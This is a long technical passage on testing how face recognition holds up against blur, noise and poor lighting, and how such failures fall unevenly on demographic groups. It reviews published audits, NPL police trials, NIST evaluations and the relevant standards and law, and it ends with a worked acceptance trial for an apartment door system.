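Models look more robust on LFW than on other datasets because LFW is easy. Seo and colleagues tested one TopoFR model on six datasets with the same ten corruptions. The averages below come from their published results.

| Dataset | Clean | Corrupted, level 1 | Corrupted, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 99.80% | 99.6% | 84.0% |
| Korean senior celebrities | 99.18% | 97.8% | 76.8% |
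| CFP-FP (frontal and profile) | 98.23% | 96.7% | 76.7% |
| AgeDB-30 (30 years apart) | 98.12% | 96.7% | 75.2% |
| CALFW (different ages) | 96.10% | 95.5% | 77.9% |
| CPLFW (different poses) | 92.93% | 91.6% | 72.5% |

At level 5, the model does between 6 and 11 points worse on the other sets than on LFW. A pair that already differs in age or pose starts closer to the threshold, so the same blur is more likely to cause a missed match. Real photographs often combine such differences with poor image quality, so an owner should test the system on pairs like those it will process.

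The results for facial distortion at levels 2, 4 and 5 are identical to two decimal places for the Korean set and CFP-FP, which contain different people. Somebody probably copied them by mistake. The effect on the averages is likely to be small, but those individual results need checking before anyone relies on them.

Seo and colleagues then tried test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model while it is in use. Their method, based on an earlier one called Tent, changes only the batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the values inside the network:

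y = γ(x − μ)/√(s² + ε) + β

where μ and s² are the mean and variance the layer expects, γ and β are a learned scale and shift, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a value averages 5 on clean photographs and 3 on foggy ones. With the stored mean of 5, everything the next layer receives is too low. Updating μ to 3 centres the values again.

The method also adjusts γ and β. Tent was designed for classifiers, which output a probability for each class, and it makes those probabilities more decisive. A face recognition model outputs an embedding instead. Seo and colleagues therefore convert the embedding's entries z₁, z₂, … into numbers that add up to 1,

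pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

and adjust γ and β to reduce the entropy, −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, averaged over a batch of photographs. Low entropy means that a few entries dominate. There is no obvious reason why this should make two photographs of one person more alike, since the entries of an embedding don't stand for people. The updated means and variances may be doing most of the work, and a test that updated only those would settle it.

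Seo and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 41.5% under the most severe corruptions. A benchmark favours the method because it supplies long runs of photographs with the same corruption at the same strength, so the layers have only one condition to adapt to. A camera in steady fog would also supply such runs, but a cloud service might receive a blurred photograph, then a dark one, then a clean one. A phone that processes one face at a time can't fill the batches of 48 or 256 photographs used in the experiments.

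Adaptation also complicates the robustness test. The score for a pair now depends on the photographs that came before it, so the same pair can pass at one time and fail at another. The tester should return the model to its original state before each run, record the order of the photographs, and repeat the run in a different order. Mixing the corruptions within a run shows whether the gains hold under realistic use. Running clean pairs straight after corrupted ones, at the original threshold, checks whether adapting to fog has raised the number of false matches in clear weather. The unadapted model produced the embeddings of the photographs on file, so the tester should also find out whether the owner plans to recompute those embeddings.

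## Checking whether failures fall unevenly on groups of people

A system that rejects 5% of genuine users overall in blurred photographs may reject 2% of one group and 12% of another. To check for this, the tester applies the same transformations to photographs of each group and compares how much the error rates rise. A difference in that rise means the system is less robust for one group, even if the error rates for both groups are equal on clean photographs.

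### Running the comparison

The tester follows these steps:

1. Assign the group labels from the original photographs, before altering anything.
2. Apply the same transformations at the same settings to every group.
3. Use one decision threshold for everyone.
4. For each group, record separately how often the system finds no face, its FNMR and its FMR.
5. Subtract each group's clean rate from its rate on the altered photographs.

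The second step only works if the faces are about the same size in each group's photographs, because the same blur in pixels is a harder test on smaller faces. For the FMR, the tester should pair people within the same group, because random pairs include many that are easy to tell apart, such as a young man and an old woman.

The rates in this table are invented. The last row counts both undetected faces and missed matches as failures.

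| | Group A, clean | Group A, blurred | Group B, clean | Group B, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No face found | 0% | 2% | 0% | 9% |
| FNMR when a face is found | 1% | 5% | 4% | 10% |
| Genuine users who fail | 1% | 6.9% | 4% | 18.1% |

Blur raises the FNMR from 1% to 5% for group A and from 4% to 10% for group B. The absolute rise is larger for group B, but the relative rise is larger for group A, whose rate is five times its clean value compared with two and a half times for group B. The absolute rise is usually more useful to an owner deciding whether to install the system, because it gives the number of extra people turned away, which is 40 per thousand in group A and 60 in group B. Anyone who compares only the final rates would attribute the whole 5-point gap between the groups to blur, although 3 points of it were already present on clean images.

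A tester who dropped the photographs with no face would miss most of the harm to group B.

### The same reversal in real results

*Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction* uses four open models to compare results for men and women, and for people with light and dark skin. It uses 3,000 same-person pairs per group from MORPH, a dataset of photographs taken in controlled conditions, at an FMR of 1%. The published "accuracy" falls below 1% in places, so it must be the share of same-person pairs accepted, and a score near 50% doesn't mean that a model is close to guessing. ResNet50 scored 52% with the eyes covered, which means it rejected nearly half of the same-person pairs.

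At the strongest blur, ArcFace's FNMR rose from 0.10% to 18.9% for men and from 0.33% to 36.5% for women. The increase in percentage points was nearly twice as large for women, but the rate grew about 190-fold for men and 110-fold for women. The rates on clean images represent roughly 3 failed pairs for men and 10 for women, so a few more failures on clean images of men would have greatly lowered the men's ratio.

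A gap can also disappear because the system fails almost everyone. When salt-and-pepper noise replaced 3% of pixels, ArcFace accepted 71.7% of men's genuine pairs and 55.9% of women's. At 9% of pixels, it accepted 3.66% of genuine pairs for both groups. Testing only the stronger noise would have shown no difference between them.

Which group does worse depends on the transformation. Multiplying the pixel values by 2.5 made ArcFace reject 84% of genuine pairs of light-skinned people and 40% of those of dark-skinned people. Light skin reaches pure white sooner, so the same setting destroys more detail in photographs of light-skinned people. Darkening might well do the opposite, so a test that includes only brightening or only darkening could be misleading about which group is at risk.

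### Face detection in three commercial services

*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) tested face detection in Amazon Rekognition, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud between 19 and 29 May 2021. It didn't test identity matching, so its results can't show who is more likely to be mistaken for someone else.

The researchers used 66,662 images from four datasets. Adience and UTKFace contain mostly cropped pictures of one person, while MIAP contains whole scenes, often with several people. The fourth, the Casual Conversations Dataset (CCD), contains videos of actors, and the researchers took one frame from each video. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities, which produced about five million altered images.

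The researchers counted an error when a service found a different number of faces in the altered image than in the original. They chose this measure because the datasets don't mark where the faces are. On 772 photographs they marked by hand, it had a correlation of 0.91 with a standard measure of detection precision.

The measure has two weaknesses for comparing groups. If a service misses a face in both the original and the altered copy, the count stays the same and the test records no error, so a group whose faces the service often misses can look robust. In a picture of several people, a changed count also doesn't show whose face the service lost.

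The table gives error rates averaged over the three services and all the corruptions.

| Comparison | Dataset | Error rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine / feminine | Adience | 19.8% / 18.8% | 1.0 points |
| Masculine / feminine | CCD | 9.6% / 8.9% | 0.7 points |
| Masculine / feminine | MIAP | 15.4% / 13.7% | 1.7 points |
| Masculine / feminine | UTKFace | both about 9.0% | not significant |
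| Darker / lighter skin | CCD | 9.7% / 8.5% | 1.2 points |
| Dim / bright light | CCD | 12.5% / 7.8% | 4.7 points |

The systems also made more errors on photos of older people in every dataset. On Adience, the odds of an error were 31% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest. On MIAP, Amazon's error rate was 145% higher for the oldest people. On CCD, however, ten extra years of age raised the likelihood of an error by only 2.3%.

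Apart from the large age gap on MIAP, most of these differences are small compared with the effect of lighting. Some look bigger in the paper's summary chart, whose caption gives an excess of roughly 25% for darker skin and 20% for masculine people on MIAP, whereas the rates in the table give 14% and 12%. With five million images, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and the 75 altered copies of each photograph are not independent evidence.

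The research group then ran the same test on three open detectors, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. Dooley, Wei and colleagues reported in *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (January 2022) that these too did worse on older and masculine-presenting people. They left out CCD because its licence might forbid altering the images.

*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up published in November, combined the two studies and replaced the face count with a stricter measure of how closely the boxes drawn around faces in the altered image matched those in the original. The commercial results still seem to come from the 2021 run, since the images and the costs are the same. The detectors did worse on masculine-presenting people in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset, and on feminine-presenting people in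 four. They always did worse on the oldest group than on the middle-aged one. On CCD, all six detectors did worse on darker skin. Neither the commercial nor the open detectors had consistently larger gaps.

The result for gender is the opposite of what earlier audits of face analysis found. Dooley and colleagues suggest this may be because hair makes women's heads take up more of the picture, but they had no data to test the idea.

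### Two-Face and its simple filters

*Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021) audited Amazon Rekognition, Microsoft Azure Face and Face++, apparently in about April 2021, judging by its access dates for the services' web pages. The tasks were to label a face as male or female, estimate age to within four years, and detect a smile. Like the detection studies, it did not test whether the services could tell if two photographs show the same person.

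The researchers call their work an "adversarial audit", but they chose filters that anyone can apply in GIMP, a free image editor, rather than searching for images that fool the services. One filter adds random noise to the colour channels, which is close to ordinary sensor noise. Another ("spread") swaps each pixel with a randomly chosen one nearby, and a third ("newsprint") turns the picture into dots like those in a printed newspaper. They used weaker noise on the smaller photographs, because stronger settings made faces unrecognisable to people.

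The main photographs came from CelebSet (80 celebrities, 20 pictures each), FairFace (7,000 pictures covering seven ethnic groups) and the Chicago Face Database, or CFD (597 people photographed in a studio). For each test, Jaiswal and colleagues grouped people by ethnicity and gender together and reported the gap between the groups with the best and worst results. These are some of the largest gaps for labelling gender.

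| Dataset | Service and filter | Gap, original | Gap, filtered | Best / worst group when filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebSet | Microsoft, noise | 1 point | 36.25 points | White women / Black men and women |
| FairFace | Amazon, noise | 10 points | 73.6 points | East Asian women / East Asian men |
| CFD | Amazon, newsprint | 7.7 points | 71.8 points | White women / Black men |
| CFD | Face++, newsprint | 21.25 points | 93.3 points | Latino men / Black women |

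Ethnicity may matter, but these gaps greatly overstate its effect. Jaiswal and colleagues interpret them mainly as harm to ethnic minorities, yet in the last three rows the best and worst groups are of opposite genders, and on FairFace they have the same ethnicity. (The paper's text names Latina women as the best group on FairFace, but the gap would still be between women and men.) A service that labelled nearly every damaged photograph "female" would be right about almost all women and wrong about almost all men. Amazon's results fit that pattern, while Face++ seems to have tended to answer "male" on the newsprint images. Tests on two smaller sets, of multiracial Americans and of Indians, support this. On newsprint images, Amazon was about 60 points less accurate for men than for women, and Face++ was more than 60 points less accurate for women than for men.

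Undetected faces distort other results, such as gender accuracy. On CelebSet pictures with added noise, Amazon's system found a face in only 20 of 1,600, and its gender accuracy was about 1.5%. Microsoft's system found a face in 683. The audit appears to count an undetected face as a wrong answer, so part of Microsoft's 36-point gap may come from failures to detect faces.

Picking the best and worst groups after seeing the results also exaggerates differences. FairFace has 14 groups of 500 photographs each. If a service were right half the time for every group, chance alone would typically put the best and worst about 8 percentage points apart. The best and worst groups can change between the original and filtered photographs, so subtracting one gap from the other doesn't give the rise in error for any particular group.

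The audit is good evidence that a service's test results go out of date. On the original CelebSet photographs, accuracy on age was 17 points lower for Amazon and 21 points lower for Microsoft than in an audit published in 2020. Microsoft's smile detection had improved by 13 points over the same period.

### A baseline for identity matching

The Caltech rapid test covers identity matching, but without added transformations. In *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) compared five cloud services: Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Luxand, Tencent and Verigram. They used Amazon and Face++ from October 2022, and the other three between April and July 2024.

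The method downloads recent photographs from web searches for a person's name. It then uses the services' own confidence scores to work out which pictures show that person, so nobody has to label them. To check the method, one of the researchers spent 200 hours labelling faces by hand. The automatic labels matched about 99.5% of the hand labels for celebrities and 97.8% for Olympic athletes.

Amazon and Verigram, two of the more accurate services, had markedly higher error rates for Asian women among the celebrities. The pattern was different among the athletes, so Knott and colleagues think it prudent to assume that much of the bias comes from the test photographs. Each group had only ten celebrities, so one or two people with unusual photographs could have a large effect.

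They measure each group's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the group's FMR and FNMR are equal. This threshold can differ between groups, but a real system uses one threshold for everyone. They also keep only images in which every service found exactly one face, so the comparison leaves out detection failures. The method depends on the services being accurate, so it would be unreliable for labelling badly damaged photographs. A tester could avoid this problem by labelling the clean photographs first and then transforming them.

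The results for these services all date from 2021 to 2024, so an owner using one of the services in October 2026 should test the current version.

### Synthetic faces

Generated faces let a tester change one property at a time and make as many pictures of each group as needed. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, generated 50,000 faces and varied their contrast, brightness, motion blur, head pose and resolution. An ArcFace model then searched for each altered face in a gallery of 167, which included about half of the people being searched for.

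As the images got worse, the model missed more people who were in the gallery, and the gaps between groups widened. Asian and Black women generally had the highest miss rates. False matches were most common near the original image quality, especially for Black women, and both the false match rate and the gaps between groups shrank as quality fell.

The experiment has three weaknesses. As in Zhu and colleagues' test, the model only had to match altered images with their own originals. The software also computed an embedding even when it found no face, so detection failures became missed matches. The most serious weakness is that the generator may produce less varied faces for some groups. Only 5% of the usable faces were labelled Black, reflecting the photographs that the generator learned from. If the generator makes Black women look too much alike, ArcFace will confuse them more often, even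 if it tells real Black women apart well. Cuellar and colleagues assume that the generator and the labels are free of error, though they acknowledge that the generator may produce too narrow a range of faces.

Human judges can help check whether a system fails more often on some groups of people. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) describes a test with 48,000 pairs of synthetic faces and 555,000 human judgements, including whether two pictures seemed to show the same person. Three open models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones. The results of such a test depend partly on how well the judges can tell people apart, so it helps to recruit judges from all the groups in the test.

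### Confounding and group labels

In collected photographs, skin tone, exposure, pose and the source of the picture often vary together. Suppose a system fails on 2% of bright photographs and 10% of dim ones, regardless of who is in them. If 80% of group A's photographs are bright but only 40% of group B's are, the overall failure rates are 3.6% for group A and 6.8% for group B. The system looks biased against group B, but only because of the lighting. Comparing the groups separately in bright and dim photographs would show that they have the same failure rates.

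Exposure seems to explain part of the gap in real data. In *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025), controlling skin brightness in each pair of photographs reduced the difference between two groups' similarity scores by about 30–58%. One method used only pairs with almost equal brightness, and another left out photographs that appeared overexposed.

Whether to match the exposure depends on the purpose of the test. A developer should match it when checking whether the recognition network is at fault. An owner who wants to know which users will be turned away should leave the exposure as it is, because if the camera at the door underexposes dark skin, people with dark skin are rejected even when the network is not at fault.

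The group labels are also judgements, and they were made differently for each dataset. In CCD, the actors gave their own age and gender, but other people rated their skin on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. In UTKFace, an algorithm assigned the labels and people checked them. Cuellar and colleagues relied on a classifier alone. Random mistakes in the labels make the gap between groups look smaller. If two equally large groups have true failure rates of 5% and 10%, and 10% of the labels in each are wrong, the tester will measure 5.5% and 9.5%.

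Mistakes and missing labels may not be random, however. The MIAP annotators marked some people's gender as "unknown". Among those who were not young, the 2021 detection study found an error rate of 19.9%, higher than for either masculine or feminine people. Dooley and colleagues suggest that many of these faces were small or partly hidden. Dropping people marked "unknown" would remove some of the hardest photographs from the test, so the tester should report them as a separate group.

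## Judging whether the results hold for real cameras and real use

The owner of a face recognition system needs to know how it will handle someone walking past a particular camera at night, but a test on a good photograph blurred with a filter only measures how it handles that file. Real use can be harder than the test because the filter leaves out some of what spoils real pictures. It can also be easier because the system often gets more than one picture of each person.

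### What a filter leaves out

In dim light, an automatic camera lengthens its exposure and amplifies the signal, which often causes both motion blur and noise. The picture may end up as bright as one taken in daylight, so a tester who only darkens a photograph may be testing an image that the camera would seldom produce.

The tester can estimate the motion blur. Adults' eyes are about 63 mm apart, so a face moving sideways at v metres a second, during an exposure of t seconds, smears across

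b = v · t · e / 0.063

pixels, where e is the number of pixels between the eyes. With 60 pixels between the eyes and a speed of 1 metre a second, an exposure of 1/250 of a second gives a blur of about 4 pixels. An exposure of 1/30 gives about 32, which is more than half the distance between the eyes. Someone walking straight towards the camera blurs much less.

The camera's software then smooths the noise, sharpens the edges and compresses the file. Smoothing spreads each random error over neighbouring pixels, so the errors no longer average out when the system shrinks the face. The earlier calculation, in which shrinking divided the noise by four, holds only for independent noise. If neighbouring pixels in a photograph of a plain grey card tend to be too bright or too dark together, independent Gaussian noise is a poor imitation of this camera's noise.

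Single-picture tests also leave out second attempts. Suppose 10% of first attempts fail. If the failures are random, only 1% of people fail twice. But if 8% of people fail every time, perhaps because of their glasses, at least 8% still fail after two attempts. A second attempt can also nearly double a stranger's chance of a false match. The tester should therefore measure error rates for complete visits, including any second attempts, as well as for single pictures.

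### Checking a filter against real captures

To find out whether a filter predicts real failures, the tester compares it with real pictures of the same people:

1. Photograph each person in good conditions with the camera that the system will use.
2. Photograph them again in measured poor conditions, recording the light level, distance, walking speed and head angle. Change one condition at a time, then try realistic combinations.
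3. Measure the noise and blur on a test card in each condition, and set the filter to match.
4. Apply the filter to the good photographs.
5. Compare the good, poor and filtered pictures with the same reference photograph, taken on another day.

The tester should set the filter using the test card, because adjusting it until the similarity scores agree would guarantee agreement and make it useless as evidence.

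Real and filtered pictures can have the same average score but very different error rates. Suppose both have a mean score of 0.52, and the threshold is 0.40. If the filtered scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the real ones 0.10, and both follow a normal distribution, the FNMR is 0.8% for the filtered pictures and 11.5% for the real ones. This can easily happen when the filter applies the same blur to everyone while real people move at different speeds. Drawing the blur from the measured range of speeds should bring the error rates closer.

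A standard way to compare whole distributions is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

D = max |F_real(s) − F_filtered(s)|

where F(s) is the share of same-person scores below s. The largest gap may lie far from the threshold, where it affects no decisions, so the tester should also report the gap at the threshold, which is the difference in FNMR.

It also matters whether the same people fail on both the real and the filtered pictures. If 24 of 200 people fail on the real pictures and 22 on the filtered ones, chance alone would put two or three people in both groups. An overlap of 18 would be good evidence that the filter exposes the same weaknesses as the camera, while an overlap of three would suggest that the similar failure rates are a coincidence.

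An owner choosing between vendors needs the systems to rank in the same order on filtered pictures as on real camera images. Four systems can finish in 24 different orders, so a random ranking would match perfectly about 4% of the time, or 17% with three systems. The comparison should also include different-person pairs, because a filter might predict missed matches well but false matches badly.

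### Police systems on real streets

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested four police face recognition systems using pictures of the same volunteers. In July and August 2022, the 405 volunteers, mostly hired extras and police cadets, walked through the crowds at five police deployments of live face recognition. NPL replayed the video through NEC's NeoFace V4, using a watchlist of the volunteers and about 178,000 police custody photographs. It also took still photographs of each volunteer with several cameras.

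The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same video. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), on Cognitec software, and *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) used the stills.

| System | Pictures | Conditions set by the testers | Conditions only observed | Result |
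|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoFace | live video | none | crowding, light, pose | 89% recognised at a threshold of 0.60 |
| Corsight | same video | none | same | 89.3% recognised at a threshold of 55 |
| Cognitec | 3,513 stills | camera, indoors or outdoors | light, expression | 99.91% ranked first; 91.9% at a threshold of 0.9 |
| Idemia | same stills | same | same | no errors at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 |

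Cognitec's software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. With the same photographs and a threshold strict enough to prevent every false match, it returned the right person in only 91.9% of searches. The first figure is relevant only if an officer looks through the candidates.

NeoFace's results show roughly how much accuracy it loses in live video. The testers took 1,143 phone photographs like those an officer might take when stopping someone. At a threshold of 0.66, NeoFace would have recognised the right person in 99.6% of them. In the live video, its recognition rate was 79%, even at a slightly easier threshold of 0.64. The people and the matching algorithm were the same, so most of the 20-point difference must come from how the cameras captured the faces and how the system selected them. Mansfield notes that compression of the saved video may also have lowered accuracy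 slightly.

Crowding was one cause. NeoFace recognised 91% of volunteers when up to 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, and 85% when there were more. On the most crowded day, it recognised 77% of volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller ones, probably because other people hid the shorter ones from the camera. Covering parts of faces with random ellipses would not reproduce this pattern.

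At the Cardiff deployment, the temperature reached 33 °C, the cameras failed, and staff installed a replacement without the usual adjustments. Faces in its video were smaller and less frontal, and NeoFace recognised far fewer people. NPL later reran the video with looser face detection settings, and accuracy recovered. The correction was sensible, but the published Cardiff figure of 94% includes it, even though people on the street that afternoon would have encountered the unadjusted system. In London, looser settings also found more faces but raised false alerts among the volunteers from ten to twelve.

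The daily results show how little one system's difficulties reveal about another's.

| Deployment | Volunteers | NeoFace | Corsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Street, 7 July | 71 | 90% | 84.2% |
| Oxford Street, 14 July | 60 | 91% | 91.0% |
| Oxford Street, 16 July | 89 | 83% | 85.4% |
| Piccadilly Circus, 28 July | 136 | 89% | 93.3% |
| Cardiff, 13 August | 45 | 94% | 91.2% |

Both systems recognised about 89% overall, but they did worst on different days, and the rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.2. Five days are too few to estimate that correlation well. Different volunteers also came each day, so a low score could be due to the conditions or to that day's faces being harder to recognise. Separating the two effects would require testing the same people in every condition, as in the transfer check.

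NPL could not study the effect of weather, because all five days were bright and sunny. Its stills are also of little use for studying blur, because photographers had to keep faces in focus and generally took another picture if the first was blurred or the person's eyes were shut. Retaking a picture is realistic for an officer with a phone, but not for a search using a frame from a shop's security camera.

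The National Physical Laboratory kept the discarded pictures as a set of outtakes, which could be very useful for testing filters because each has a real fault and can be compared with a good photograph of the same person. Mansfield also suggests reusing the study's photographs and video by degrading them in a controlled way. None of the four tests did this, so they don't show how well synthetic corruption predicts failures on the street.

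### How much repeated visits add

The Corsight test also helps in planning the size of a trial. The volunteers made 3,988 walks past the cameras, about ten each. If every walk were independent, the standard error of the recognition rate would be about 0.5 percentage points. The National Physical Laboratory instead calculated each person's rate first and got a standard error of 0.9 points. Ten walks by one person therefore gave only about as much information as one walk each by three people.

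In the formula for photographs that share a person, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27, which also gives an estimate for second attempts. Corsight missed 10.7% of walks. If misses were independent, it would miss the same person twice in a row 1.1% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.27 the figure is 3.7%. The rate may be higher still for someone who tries a door again within seconds, in the same light and wearing the same hat.

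### NIST's operational photographs

NIST's current FRTE evaluations replaced its earlier series in July 2023, according to Neurotechnology, a vendor that takes part. They are still running, and another vendor, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced a result from the search evaluation in August. NIST's 2017 verification report used visa photographs, mugshots and images from child exploitation cases. The current evaluations also use pictures from staffed border lanes and unattended kiosks, and some of these pictures contain more than one face. ROC, also a vendor, describes tests that compare visa photographs with border pictures, and border pictures with each other. The results are given as the FNMR at an FMR of one in a million.

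These tests use much more realistic pictures than a synthetic benchmark, but NIST does not control the conditions in which the pictures are taken. If a system does worse on kiosk pictures, the cause could be height, pose, light, or a second person in the frame. A border agency can use the results to see which system suits its kiosks, but a developer can't use them to identify which fault to fix.

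A system's rank can vary with the source of the pictures. Biometric Update's *Accura Scan reports strong face biometric accuracy results across NIST categories* describes an algorithm that ranked in the top 40 of 560 on border pictures in February 2024, in the top 60 on kiosk pictures, and 77th at matching visa photographs to border pictures. Differences in error rates near the top may be tiny, so these ranks don't prove that the algorithm handles one kind of picture badly, but they are a good reason to look up the category closest to the intended use.

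NIST also evaluates software that measures faults in face pictures. It tests how well the software can tell, for example, whether the eyes are open and how many pixels separate them, including on turned heads. For software that gives one overall quality score, NIST compares the score with the average FNMR of 15 recognition algorithms. An owner can use such software to log head angles and face sizes at the door. An overall score needs more caution, because a score that tracks the average of 15 algorithms may not predict the failures of the one the owner bought.

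### What standards and law require

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in general, not just face recognition. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a full standard on formal methods, which include mathematical certificates. Part 3, on statistical methods, is the closest to the tests described here, but it was still a draft when voting on it closed in 2026. A vendor that claims to follow "ISO/IEC 24029" should say which part it means.

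The draft of Part 3, from ISO/IEC (2025), would require the organisation to do the following:

- describe the intended conditions of use, and set and justify the pass marks before the assessment;
- test each kind of disturbance separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations;
- regularly collect data from actual use and check it against the same pass marks, more often where the risk is higher;
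- repeat the original tests when it re-evaluates the system.

It also describes paired data in which only the condition under test differs, like the data the transfer check produces. It sets no general pass mark. One of its methods counts a system as robust if performance drops by less than a chosen limit. Used alone, this method would pass a system whose FNMR rises from 10% to 11% and fail one whose FNMR rises from 1% to 4%, so an owner should set a maximum error rate as well as a maximum drop.

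Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets no numerical thresholds. It requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings, and have suitable protection against attacks such as adversarial examples.

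The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new application dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Anyone drafting a contract should use the amended text. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in colour.

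The 2024 list of high-risk systems includes remote biometric identification, such as a camera that searches a crowd for people on a watchlist. It excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, which would probably include a door that checks a resident's face against the photograph linked to their key fob.

UK College of Policing guidance suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 for most live deployments, the National Physical Laboratory reports. About 38,000 people passed on the busiest day in Oxford Street, so that limit would have allowed about 38 false alerts. At Corsight's estimated rate for a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 55, there would have been about seven.

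### A worked acceptance decision

All the figures in this example are illustrative. An apartment building wants to install face recognition at its front door. A resident taps a key fob, and the system compares their face with the photograph linked to that fob. After two failed attempts, the resident calls the night porter. The owner logs pictures and light levels at the door for two weeks and then agrees these terms with the vendor:

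| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Light on the face | 20 to 5,000 lux |
| Face size | at least 60 pixels between the eyes |
| Motion blur | up to 4 pixels |
| Noise on a grey card | standard deviation up to 0.03 |
| Head turn | up to 20 degrees |
| FMR per visit | at most 1 in 10,000 |
| FNMR per visit | below 5%, with 95% confidence |
| Visits with no decision | below 3%, with 95% confidence |

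A visit includes two attempts, which can double the risk of a false match, so the vendor sets the threshold for a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 20,000 per attempt.

Next, the owner works out how many people to recruit. Each person makes one visit in each condition, so the visits in a condition are independent. A result matching any row in the next table would show, with 95% confidence, that the FNMR is below 5%. The last column gives the chance that a good system, with a true FNMR of 2%, would pass.

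| People | Failures allowed | Chance that a good system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% |
| 208 | 5 | 76% |
| 260 | 7 | 85% |

The smallest trial protects the owner as well as the largest, but it would reject a good system 70% of the time. The owner chooses 260 and recruits 270 people in case some visits end with no decision. Up to three such visits out of 270 would meet the 3% limit. If only 90 people were available, ten visits each would give about as much information, assuming the correlation in the Corsight test also applies here. But the simple pass marks in the table would no longer be valid, and a fault affecting one person in a hundred could easily be missed.

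The 260 people form 33,670 different-person pairs, too few to check a false match rate limit of 1 in 20,000. The owner therefore compares their door pictures with photographs of 2,000 other people who have agreed to take part, which gives 520,000 comparisons. A few people may cause most of the false matches, as in the NeoFace test, where seven volunteers caused all twelve false alerts at a threshold of 0.60. The owner checks for this by resampling people. In an apartment building, relatives need a separate check. Mansfield's volunteers included identical twins, whose photographs scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other. That is within the usual range for two photographs of the same person, so a twin who borrowed the other's fob would probably get in.

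Each extra condition in the live trial gives a good system another chance to fail. A system with an 85% chance of passing in each condition has only about a 52% chance of passing in all four, if the conditions are independent. The owner therefore runs the live trial in just two conditions, ordinary daylight and a dim evening with people walking, and tests the rest of the agreed ranges with filtered photographs.

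| Live trial | No decision (limit 3 of 270) | Failed matches (limit 7 of 260) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 1 | 3 | pass |
| Dim evening | 2 | 9 | fail |

The evening FNMR is 3.5%, but with nine failures the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The owner accepts the system for daytime use and has the porter keep checking faces in the evening. The vendor adds a lamp above the door, and the owner repeats the evening trial with new people. The owner keeps the limit at seven failures, because relaxing it after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of agreeing on it in advance.

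The contract also requires tests before any change to the model, the face detector or the camera's software. The vendor resets the threshold to the agreed FMR and runs the old and new versions on the regression set and on a fresh batch of filtered photographs. In the fresh batch, the owner counts the people who fail only with the new version and those who fail only with the old one. If the versions were equally good and five people's results changed, there would be only about a 3% chance that all five were new failures, so such a result blocks the update until the vendor passes another live trial. A new camera, lamp or mounting position always requires a live trial, because the filters were matched to the old setup. The owner also repeats the evening trial with 270 people once a year, even if nothing has changed.
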